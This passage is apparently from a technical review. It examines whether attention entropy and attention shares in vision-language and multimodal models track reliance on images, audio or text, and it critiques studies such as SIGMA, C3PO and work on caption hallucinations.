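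Salazar and colleagues also showed that the text tokens contain enough visual information by themselves. They gave the model random noise instead of an image and inserted text vectors from its run on the real image. Among questions it had originally answered correctly, the model got 81.9% right when naming objects in natural images and at least 94.9% in the other settings. For these tests, they considered only the valid answers to each task. Without that restriction, the model answered "center" for 399 of the 400 synthetic location questions.

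They argue that knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, while patching with two real images shows which connection it normally uses. In object naming, for example, the model normally reads the image directly but can fall back on the text. Patching has a weakness too, because the patched text contradicts the original image. The test shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but the model might combine them when they agree.

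### The model's own words can replace the image

When a model writes out its reasoning, visual information can also pass into the words of the answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied at what point in its answer Qwen2.5-VL-32B stops needing direct access to the image (*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*).

In their main test, the model saw coloured shapes in four quadrants. The conversation already included a first question, asking which quadrant contained a particular shape, and its correct answer. The model then had to reason step by step about how many objects of a given colour were in that quadrant. The researchers blocked attention from the answer to the image either just before the model named the first colour it needed or after it had written enough to determine the count. They did not change the vectors the model had already computed.

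Blocking attention before the model had named any of these colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 0.0 points after the model had written enough. When the question's tokens could not attend to the image, the corresponding losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points.

To check that the early loss wasn't just a disruption, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image's keys and values with those from an image with a different count. This moved answers towards the new image's count at the earlier point, but they observed no such shift at the later point. Recolouring an object in an irrelevant quadrant changed accuracy by only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

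The answer relied on the image even though access to it no longer matters after the colours appear, because a different image at the start would have led the model to write different colours. Blocking attention partway through measures only the remaining need for direct access, so the result is not comparable with an entropy averaged over the whole answer.

Visual information can remain outside the words of an answer. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of an answer and had the model process them again, with or without letting the question attend to the image. They then blocked the answer's access to the image from the next token on. For text generated with full access, accuracy fell by 6 points when the question could attend to the image and 14 points when it couldn't. For text generated while the question had no access, the losses were 16 and 36 points, respectively. The 64 tokens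 were identical within each comparison, so the difference must come from the vectors the model computed while processing them or from what it generated next.

The model used the image at a different stage when it gave only a final number than when it first reasoned in words. For number-only answers, blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image in the earlier layers reduced accuracy, but blocking the answer's tokens had no observed effect. The entropy of the answer's attention therefore does not measure the step where visual information entered the text. When the model reasoned first, blocking the answer's tokens did have an effect. This effect disappeared when the model was given the same instruction to reason but forced to answer immediately, so the instruction alone did not cause it.

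Osaka and colleagues found similar differences between short and reasoned answers on real photos, but the colour-naming results come from one model and synthetic scenes. By the later point in an answer, the model has also generated more text, and the number it will give may already be fixed, so the experiment doesn't prove that writing the colours made the image unnecessary.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

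Researchers had already debated how well attention weights reflect an input's influence on the output in text-only models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most of these models used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

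Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word, and how much the output changed when they removed it. In movie reviews, the average rank correlations between attention and these measures were about 0.37 and 0.30. In posts about hockey and baseball, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. The two measures generally agreed more with each other than with attention, though Jain and Wallace caution that neither is a ground truth and that irrelevant words may lower the correlations.

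They then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. In patients' records that indicated diabetes, however, a few words were decisive, and changing the weights did change the output.

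In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. They called the results for single weights "tentatively positive", but in many cases neither removal changed the model's decision. The survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes similar findings. Higher weights generally had more effect, but groups of weights usually did not account for everything that determined the decision.

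Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new weights for each text independently. When a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number, many sets of weights can produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

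They therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could change less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested before the predictions were affected. On movie reviews, one such model's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405 (the maximum is about 0.69), while its output probabilities differed by an average of 0.014.

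In another test, they gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On diabetes records, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights for all words, and 0.503 with weights from the imitating models. On movie reviews, the score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitating models' weights. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words were useful, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

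The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Using entropy to measure reliance requires a faithful explanation, so defending attention as a plausible one doesn't support that use. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* also analyses the transformed vectors, which both sides leave out when they compare weights.

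### Which objections apply to entropy

Shuffling attention weights doesn't change their joint entropy, because it only reorders them. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test therefore can't show whether a change in entropy would affect the output. Shuffling did change the prediction in some cases, such as the diabetes records, so the output can change while the entropy stays the same. In a multimodal model, shuffling weights within the image would leave all three entropies unchanged, but shuffling them between text and image could change each modality's share of attention, and therefore the between-modality entropy.

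The searches for alternative weights are also limited evidence about entropy, because they maximised the distance between two sets of weights, which can be large even when the entropies are equal. In one example from Wiegreffe and Pinter, the entropies do differ. For a positive movie review, Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one word, which gives an entropy of 0. The imitating model gave more than one word a weight above 0.1, which requires an entropy of at least 0.47 bits. Both predicted a positive review with a score above 0.998.

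Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler test is the most relevant to entropy. They trained models whose attention was always uniform, so the normalised entropy was 1 for every text, and compared their F1 scores with those of ordinary models.

| Task | Learned attention | Even attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
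| Short sentiment texts | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that several of these tasks don't need learned attention and are therefore poor tests of whether attention explains anything. The results also show that a model can rely entirely on its input when attention entropy is at its maximum, since these models had only the text to work from. The even cross-attention weights in *SIGMA* are a multimodal case of the same problem. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's models with even attention were trained separately, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing the entropy of an existing model.

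The original weights had an advantage in the simpler network because they identified the right words. Entropy doesn't show which words received the weight, so this advantage isn't evidence that entropy is useful either.

Some of the 2019 findings may not transfer to current models. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train imitating models with different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference, but the method failed to produce different weights. Alternative weights may therefore be harder to find outside simple classification. Current models also have hundreds of heads across many layers, rather than one attention layer just before the output.

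Jain and Wallace attribute the weak correlations to the LSTM, which mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the vector weighted for one word may also contain information about others. When they used a simpler network that kept the words separate, the correlation between attention weights and the output's sensitivity to each word rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 in movie reviews. The same explanation applies to transformers, which mix tokens at every layer. Salazar and colleagues' patching results show that the vector at a text token can contain the visual information that decides the answer.

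The objection that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model also applies less to newer experiments. Zhang and colleagues applied one rule to the keys of visual sinks and let the model compute the new weights, instead of searching for convenient weights for each example. Attention knockout overrides the weights, but it also follows a fixed rule, and later layers can respond to the change.

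## Tests of attention patterns against reliance

Five studies measured a multimodal model's attention and also intervened on the model or its input, so their results can be used to compare attention with reliance. Two computed within-modality entropy, and the other three tracked attention shares. None computed between-modality entropy, but several of their results are relevant to it.

### Equal entropies, unequal reliance

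*SIGMA* provides the cleanest test of entropy. It uses 275 interviews between a virtual interviewer and adults in the United States. Its model predicts each person's answers to an eight-item depression questionnaire from the transcript, voice and face. The model has six cross-attention modules, one for each ordered pair of modalities, so text attends to audio in one module and audio attends to text in another.

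All six modules had a normalised entropy of 1.000 in each of five training runs. Swapping transcripts between test participants changed 81–82% of the predicted total scores. Swapping video changed 5%, or about three participants' scores, and swapping audio changed none.

The modules that read the transcript had the same entropy as those that read the audio or the video, so no rule based on entropy could have ranked the transcript first. Each module averages its value vectors. The transcript average differs between participants in ways that help predict their scores, but the audio average apparently does not.

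The researchers attribute the even weights to the small outputs of the model's encoders. Nothing rescales the attention scores, so they stay close together and the softmax gives them nearly equal weights. Even with a ratio that rounds to 1.000, the weights in an interview of median length (80 utterances) could typically differ from 1/80 by about 7%.

Training a separate model on each modality gave the same ranking as the swaps. Agreement between predicted and actual scores, measured by a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.746 with the transcript alone, 0.016 with video alone and 0.002 with audio alone. The full model reached 0.762. Replacing its cross-attention with attention inside each modality lowered this to 0.760, a drop well within the variation between training runs.

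The test has several limits. With 56 test participants, finding no changed predictions is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 5%. The count also uses only the most probable answer to each questionnaire item, so it misses small shifts in the probabilities. The model is not a full transformer, because its encoders are recurrent networks that pass information between utterances before the cross-attention. The researchers also trained the text encoder first and froze it while they trained the rest. The combined model therefore started with a working text predictor, which may have increased its reliance on text.

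These limits affect how far the result generalises more than they affect the comparison. The entropies didn't reflect whatever made the model rely on the transcript. This is good evidence against the strong hypothesis, though only for within-modality entropy, the one kind a cross-attention module has.

Interview length can also distort a test of reliance. The researchers filled shorter interviews with zeros. When they let the encoders process these zeros, the audio-only and video-only models reached an agreement of about 0.2, apparently by detecting how long the interview was. The number of utterances alone gives an agreement of 0.141. In such a model, swapping the audio would also swap its length, so reliance on length could look like reliance on sound. The main models avoid this because their encoders stop at the end of each interview.

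### Concentrated attention from images to text

Zhu and Wu compared concatenation models, which attach a pretrained vision encoder to a language model, with native models, which learn to represent images and text within one system. In layers 8 to 15, the attention from image tokens to text had a median normalised entropy of 0.046–0.192 in three concatenation models. The median was 0.301 in the native model SOLO and 0.497 in the native model EVE.

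They then masked a few text tokens that attracted concentrated attention and tested the models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a photo. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Model | Type | Original | Masked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | Concatenation | 87.5 | 44.6 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | Concatenation | 86.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 |
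| Cambrian | Concatenation | 86.4 | 36.3 | 50.1 |
| SOLO | Native | 78.6 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| EVE | Native | 85.0 | 53.8 | 31.2 |

The models with lower entropy lost more. Zhu and Wu conclude that image processing in the concatenation models relies on a small set of text tokens. But some of this pattern would appear even if text mattered equally in all five models, because masking a few tokens removes much more of the attention when it is concentrated on those tokens than when it is spread out.

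A control with randomly chosen text tokens would help, but Zhu and Wu report none. POPE questions are short, and hiding "bottle" in "Is there a bottle in the image?" would make the question unanswerable. The masked scores look more like a general breakdown than a loss of one kind of information. If half the correct answers are "yes", random guessing gives an F1 of about 50, and four of the five models scored below that. F1 also gives no credit for a correct "no", so a model that started answering "no" to nearly everything would score close to zero while getting about half the questions right.

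The low entropy could also come from the order of the prompt. Under a causal mask, image tokens can attend only to text that comes before the image, but Zhu and Wu divide by the logarithm of the number of all text tokens. If only 2 of 60 text tokens come before the image, the normalised entropy can't exceed log 2 / log 60, or 0.17, even when image tokens attend to both equally. With 5 tokens before the image, the limit is 0.39. Zhu and Wu don't discuss this limit, and differences in prompt layout could account for some of the gap between the models.

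A causal mask with the image first prevents image tokens from attending to later text, so their attention to text is zero in any model. *Process then Retrieve* reports an average of exactly zero for Qwen2-VL-2B and interprets it as a sign of textual bias, although such a mask would produce the same result. In PaliGemma-3B, where the image also came first, the average was small but above zero, as one would expect if that model lets image tokens attend to later text.

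An attention sink could also cause the low entropy. If one of 40 text tokens receives 90% of the image's attention to text and the others share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is 0.19, and at 97% it is 0.07. Both values fall within the range for the concatenation models. In Cambrian, image tokens also gave more than 0.6 of their total attention to text, and such a large share combined with low entropy is typical of a sink. Zhu and Wu excluded special tokens, which rules out the most obvious candidate, the beginning-of-sequence token, but ordinary tokens can also act as sinks.

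In a second experiment, Zhu and Wu added random noise to the models' internal vectors and tested them on MMBench, a general benchmark of questions about images. Noise in layers 0 to 7 lowered the native models' scores by 20.6–24.1 points and the concatenation models' scores by 8.9–13.4. Noise in layers 16 to 32 affected the concatenation models more, lowering their scores by 17.9–19.8 points, compared with 10.9–13.7 for the native models. These results support their claim that native models combine the modalities earlier. They provide little evidence about the entropies, which come from layers 8 to 15, and don't separate reliance on images from reliance on text.

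Zhu and Wu tested an entropy measure, but only against the effect of removing selected text tokens. They never removed the image, so their results can't show whether low entropy accompanies uneven reliance on the two modalities. They also measured entropy on caption-style inputs and performance drops on POPE questions, so the two can't be compared example by example.

### Attention that follows the task

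The best evidence that attention signals reliance concerns shares of attention rather than entropy. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave four models a photo of a fruit and a maths puzzle. The models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using a fixed sentence for each. The puzzle was unrelated to the photo, so the researchers knew which modality each part of the answer required.

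The researchers averaged attention over all layers and heads. The image's share peaked when a model was about to name the fruit, and the puzzle's share peaked when it was about to give the number. When they asked for the number first, the peaks changed places.

They then blocked attention to the image at different moments, for the token being generated and for every earlier token after the image. The table shows how often the models named the fruit correctly.

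| Model | No blocking | Blocked during "The fruit in the image is" | Blocked at the fruit's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 65.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 69.5% | 28.5% |

This comparison is controlled because only the timing of the block differs, whereas Wu and colleagues' five-bucket test compared different questions. Here the image's share rose when the model needed the image. The remaining accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect information from the image, because some models guessed likely answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, often answered "apple" or "banana".

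Changes in an input's share of attention were more informative than the size of the share. In some models, the first token of the prompt received about 0.3 of the attention throughout the answer. With this token blocked, accuracy on the fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 64.8% to 67.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. To remove such constant effects, Varun Gupta and colleagues subtracted each input's average share before looking for peaks. The resulting values can be negative, so their entropy is undefined.

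The researchers also tried a weaker block that affected only the token about to produce the fruit's name. This lowered accuracy less than the stronger block did in both 7B models, to 33.4% instead of 15.0% in LLaVA-OneVision and to 46.7% instead of 28.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the visual information therefore reached the answer through other tokens, as Salazar and colleagues also found in Qwen3-VL-4B.

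A further experiment increased attention instead of blocking it. The models saw a photo with a caption that misstated how two objects were arranged, and had to state both the arrangement in the photo and the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to text for both parts of the answer, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from image to text as the task required. The researchers multiplied the attention weights on one modality and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. They increased attention either to the image throughout the answer or to the relevant modality at the word where the answer began to state each arrangement. The figures are the percentages of answers with both parts correct.

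| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Relevant modality boosted when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

The timed boost shows that attention weights can affect which information the model uses. Boosting attention to the image throughout often reduced accuracy even on the part about the photo, from 55.7% to 29.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The timed version requires knowing which modality each word depends on, which the fixed answer format provided here but ordinary conversation would not.

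In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the boost multiplied the boosted modality's share of attention by about 11, so that share must have started below 1/11, or about 9%. If the image had 5% of the attention, the boost would have raised this to 55%, and the entropy of the split between the image and everything else would have risen from 0.29 to 0.99 bits. In that case, higher entropy would accompany better use of the image.

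### Heads that copy from a misleading prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that contradict a picture. The researchers chose photos whose objects a model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more than were there, such as four waterlilies in a photo of three. The model follows the text if it repeats the false number, and must draw on the image to give the true one.

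They removed attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average over all tokens, and recorded how often the model switched to the true count. They then took the heads whose removal caused the most switches and removed them together, 3 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 10 in each of the other two models. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

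| Model | Repeated the false number | After removing random heads | After removing selected heads | Largest rise in the image's attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 0.121 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 0.053 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 0.037 |

After the researchers removed the selected heads, the models gave the true count in 71–78% of cases, up from 31–46%. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions stayed about the same or improved, so the models could still answer without these heads. Attention and reliance changed in the same direction in all three models. The random-head control makes this one of the better interventions in the literature.

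The size of the attention shift is harder to interpret. Janus-Pro had the smallest shift but the largest gain in true counts, 40 percentage points compared with 32 for LLaVA-OneVision and 33 for Qwen2-VL. With false colours instead of false numbers, copying fell by 94 points in LLaVA-OneVision, 59 in Qwen2-VL and 41 in Janus-Pro, which matches the order of the attention shifts. Three models are too few to decide between these results.

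The last column of the table also lists only the largest change across all layers, which may exaggerate the effect. The paper reports the random-head control for answers but not for attention, so removing any heads might cause some of the shift in attention. The models also wrote different answers after the intervention. Since the researchers measured attention from the answer's tokens, the new wording may have caused part of the shift, rather than the reverse.

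The researchers found no consistent pattern connecting the selected heads' attention with copying. In LLaVA-OneVision, the most influential head attended mainly to nearby text, as expected of a head that copies from a prompt. In Janus-Pro, the most influential head attended almost entirely to image tokens, yet removing it made the model follow the image more often. The corresponding head in Qwen2-VL attended to both text and image tokens.

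They did not compute entropy, but their attention maps suggest that between-modality entropy would be low for the heads in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, one of which attends mostly to text and the other mostly to the image, and higher for the head in Qwen2-VL. All three heads promoted copying from the text, so neither the entropy nor the favoured modality would have identified their role.

A larger image share can raise or lower the between-modality entropy, depending on the starting share. If LLaVA-OneVision's image share rose by 0.12 from 0.20, the entropy would rise from 0.72 to 0.90 bits. The same increase from 0.70 would lower the entropy from 0.88 to 0.68 bits.

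### Removing the heads that attend most to the image

*Process then Retrieve* took the opposite approach and suppressed heads that seemed to favour the image. The researchers chose the PaliGemma-3B heads with the highest average attention to image tokens and had another vision-language model judge the results.

| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Answers to questions judged accurate |
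|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

As the researchers suppressed more heads, captions became less accurate and attention spread from the main subject across the image. With 50 heads suppressed, the captions became more generic and seemed to draw heavily on what the model had learned from text. This is some evidence that the model uses the image less when its attention within the image is diffuse.

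However, suppressing 20 heads did not change accuracy on questions. The paper uses samples of 100 to 200 examples, so the rise to 72% could easily be chance. The researchers report that the model gave more answers that sounded plausible but did not fit the picture, although the judge's overall ratings did not fall. Questions may need less visual detail than captions, or the model may have guessed some answers correctly from text alone.

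The experiment has no control with random heads, so we don't know how much worse the captions would have become if any 20 heads had been suppressed. That matters because Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its importance. The maps may also be diffuse simply because the average leaves out the suppressed heads. If those heads were the ones that focused on the subject, the average would be more diffuse without them even if the attention in every other head stayed the same.

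The researchers inspected maps and did not compute an entropy, and maps over image patches could at most support a claim about within-image entropy.

### The studies compared

| Study | Quantity measured | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SIGMA* | Within-modality entropy | Swapped one modality between participants | All cross-attention entropies were 1.000, but 81–82% of predictions changed for the transcript, 5% for video and 0% for audio |
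| Zhu and Wu | Within-modality entropy and attention share | Masked text tokens that attracted concentrated attention | POPE scores fell by 42.9–50.1 points in models with low entropy and 31.2–34.8 in models with higher entropy; no random-token control |
| Varun Gupta and colleagues | Attention share | Blocked or boosted attention at chosen moments | Blocking the image mattered when the model named the fruit but not just before; timed boosts improved answers |
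| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | Attention share | Removed selected heads, with random heads as a control | Copying fell to 1.4–10.2% and the image's share rose, but the heads' own attention did not explain their role |
| *Process then Retrieve* | Attention share and attention maps | Suppressed the heads that attended most to the image | Accurate captions fell from 83% to 66% with 20 heads suppressed, while accuracy on questions stayed at 68%; no random-head control |

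## Attention entropy and correct answers

Many papers compare attention entropy with whether a model's answer is right or whether the model hallucinates, meaning it states something the input doesn't support. The practical reason is that benchmarks come with answer keys. But a model can answer correctly without relying on the image, as in the banana example, or rely on it and still be wrong.

Attention entropy could track a model's reliance on images perfectly without predicting whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about photos. For 50 of them, it relies on the photo and gets 35 right, misreading the rest. For the other 50, it ignores the photo and also gets 35 right, because the most likely answer is often correct. An entropy measure that separated these two sets perfectly would have zero correlation with correctness. Entropy could also predict correctness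 without tracking reliance. For example, clear photos might produce both focused attention and right answers, even if the model relied on every photo equally.

Hallucinated words can depend on the image too. A model captioning a photo of a kitchen may mention a spoon that isn't there, and replacing the photo with one of a beach would probably remove the spoon from the caption.

### Higher between-modality entropy in C3PO

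The main result on between-modality entropy comes from the C3PO benchmark, which Mukherjee and colleagues published in August 2026. It has more than 3,300 questions about combinations of video, audio and images. These include composition tasks, where the model must combine information from several inputs, and conflict tasks, where one input contradicts another. For example, a video shows a man losing his grip on a television while a voice says he tripped over a toolbox. Models answer in a few words, and Qwen3-Omni, another multimodal model, checks each answer against the correct one. On four models' answers, its verdicts matched Gemini-3-Flash's 93% of the time on average.

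The table shows how much higher the entropy in the middle layers was for right answers than for wrong ones, in bits, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Conflict tasks | Composition tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.168 (0.140 to 0.197) | 0.016 (−0.011 to 0.042) |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.052 (0.016 to 0.088) | 0.050 (0.011 to 0.091) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.053 (0.020 to 0.088) | 0.090 (0.055 to 0.123) |

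Five of the six intervals exclude zero. Because text receives most of the attention in these models, higher entropy generally means that audio and images receive more. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on conflict tasks, average entropy was 0.81 bits for right answers and 0.64 bits for wrong ones. If audio and images split the rest of the attention equally, these values correspond to text shares of about 83% and 88%.

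The differences are small compared with the variation between samples. Pooled over the three models, right answers had higher entropy than wrong ones, by 0.43 standard deviations in conflict tasks and 0.21 in composition tasks. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, these differences correspond to an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of about 0.62 for conflict tasks and 0.56 for composition tasks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one.

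Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that attention which concentrates too early is a precursor to failure. They did not change the entropy to see whether the answers changed, so the result is only a correlation. They also measured the entropy while the models were following an instruction to describe the audio and the image, not during the run that produced the right or wrong answer. The entropy may reflect how easily the model can perceive a sample, and questions about samples that are easy to describe may also be easy to answer.

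Another problem is that the entropy doesn't cover video. Many samples combine video and audio without an image, so they have only two shares, text and audio, and their maximum entropy is 1 bit instead of 1.58.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got only 12% of conflict tasks right when they had video and audio but no image, compared with about 44% when they also had an image. From the benchmark's sample counts, we can estimate that samples without an image made up about 20% of its right answers on conflict tasks and 50% of its wrong ones. If samples without an image had entropy 0.3 bits lower on average, that alone would produce a gap of 0.09 bits between right and wrong answers, about half of the observed 0.168. For composition tasks, the proportions are about 42% and 47%, so the same assumption would produce a gap of 0.015 bits, close to the observed 0.016.

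This calculation assumes that the attention analysis covered the same mix of samples as the benchmark, and the 0.3 bits is only an illustration. The mix also can't explain the whole difference in entropy, because in Gemma-3n, samples without an image made up about 46% of both right and wrong answers on composition tasks, yet right answers still had higher entropy. Comparing right and wrong answers within each combination of inputs would show how much of the difference remains.

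Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison between task types is less informative than it looks, because it relies on cosine similarity, which stays high whenever the same modality dominates attention in both. They expected contradictions to spread attention more evenly. For each of four models, they compared the average shares of attention on text, audio and images in conflict tasks with those in composition tasks. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 for every model, so they concluded that the models resolve conflicts after the attention step. However, shares of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with shares of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, even though their entropies are 0.65 and 0.92 bits.

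### What C3PO counts as a dominance failure

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that 86–95% of failures are "dominance" failures, in which the model uses only one modality. The rest are failures to combine the inputs fully. The abstract attributes this finding to attention probes, but the percentages cover ten models, and the researchers could measure attention shares in only four. They must therefore have classified failures in the other six some other way, and they state no rule for assigning a failure to a category.

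In a breakdown of six task templates, the four categories add up to between 50% and 95% of cases, depending on the template. If the remaining cases are correct answers, dominance accounts for 84–94% of the failures in each template, which is consistent with the headline figure. However, the percentages don't show how anyone decided that a particular failure came from dominance.

For some conflict tasks, the answer is good evidence of which modality the model relied on. One video shows a board digging into the sand and throwing its rider, but the audio contains a false claim that the front of the board snapped off. Gemini-3.1-Pro repeated this claim, so it evidently relied on the audio. A wrong answer to a composition task is harder to classify, because a model can combine both inputs and still misinterpret one of them.

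The dominance labels and the attention shares don't always point to the same modality. In the template about mismatched background sounds, an average of 52% of cases across the models were failures dominated by audio. Yet text received most of the attention in all four models for which the researchers measured it. They don't report attention shares for this template separately, but audio could have received most of the attention there only if the shares differed unusually from the overall pattern. If the labels are right, these models often followed the audio while attending mainly to text.

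The text shares also include attention to the chat template's tokens, some of which may be attention sinks. The prompt text in C3PO contains little task information, so attention to it doesn't mean that the model relied more on written evidence than on sound or pictures.

### No correlation for spatial entropy

In May 2026, Mann and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is more trustworthy when its attention within the image is sharply focused. They studied LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their 3,090 items consisted of 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts.

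The correlation between spatial entropy and correctness was −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.024. The number of separate regions that received strong attention had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness. These near-zero correlations don't seem to result only from pooling different models and tasks, which can hide correlations that run in opposite directions. On questions about the presence of objects alone, the AUROC of these spatial measures was between 0.501 and 0.505 in each model.

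Focused attention can accompany a wrong answer. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention on a single region around the dog, with entropy among the lowest 15%, but wrongly answered "no". Mann and colleagues also found scattered attention in about 22% of the correct cases they examined for LLaVA. Most of these involved questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, which a model can answer from the general look of the image.

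Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. This is evidence that the models relied on the image, although the study didn't compare this with masking the same number of random patches. The study found no relationship between spatial entropy and correctness, and it didn't test whether entropy predicts how much an individual answer depends on the image.

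A classifier can extract more information from attention than entropy captures. The researchers trained a neural network on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers to predict which answers were correct.

| Signal from LLaVA-1.5-7B | AUROC for correct answers |
|---|---|
| Spatial entropy | 0.504 |
| Trained classifier using attention maps | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
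| Trained classifier using the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 |

A hidden state is a token's activation vector at some layer. The attention classifier had 18,432 inputs, one for each patch in each layer, so it could learn which locations and layers mattered. Its score of 0.725 shows that attention maps contain some information about correctness, but it doesn't show that their entropy does, because entropy discards the locations.

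The advantage of hidden states also varies between models. A classifier using them reached 0.971 in Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 in PaliGemma. A signal that predicts correctness almost perfectly does not necessarily measure reliance, for the same reason as with entropy.

Mann and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation partly to what they call symbolic detachment. In LLaVA, attention to the image narrows sharply at layer 2 and then changes little for about 28 layers, so the attention map may be out of date by the time the model computes its answer. This can't be the general explanation, because PaliGemma doesn't show the pattern and its spatial entropy predicted correctness no better. They also caution that attention and correctness might be more closely related in larger models.

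### Diffuse attention at hallucinated words

Studies of image captions do find a relationship. They usually have a model describe photos from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. A method called CHAIR then compares the objects named in the caption with the labels. Any named object that isn't in the photo counts as a hallucination.

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that attention over image patches had higher entropy at hallucinated words than at correct ones (p < 0.01). The experiments mainly used LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one example, attention for the correct word "computer" was concentrated on the computer, while attention for the hallucinated "potted plant" was scattered across the image. The p-value is evidence that the averages differ, but it doesn't measure how well entropy separates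 hallucinated words from correct ones.

Their formula mixes spread with the image's share of attention, because it uses the original attention weights without rescaling them to sum to 1 within the image. If s is the image's share and H(image) the within-image entropy, the formula gives

D = −s log₂ s + s H(image)

If attention is spread evenly over 576 image patches, D is 2.30 bits when the image receives 20% of the attention and 1.25 bits when it receives 10%, even though the spread within the image is the same. Li and colleagues also found that hallucinated words tend to occur when the image's share is low. Because a lower share usually reduces D, the higher values at hallucinated words probably reflect attention that is more spread out within the image.

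This spread may come from disagreement between heads. The researchers averaged the heads' attention maps before computing entropy. When each map sums to 1, the entropy of the average is

H(average map) = average H(head) + average KL(head ‖ average map)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Li and colleagues measured it separately and found that it increased with the model's uncertainty about the next word, for both correct and hallucinated words. Diffuse attention might therefore be a sign that the model is uncertain rather than that it is ignoring the image.

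Hallucinations also tended to come late in the caption, when the image's share of attention had already declined, so comparing early correct words with late hallucinated ones partly measures how attention changes as the answer gets longer. Matching words by position would remove this effect.

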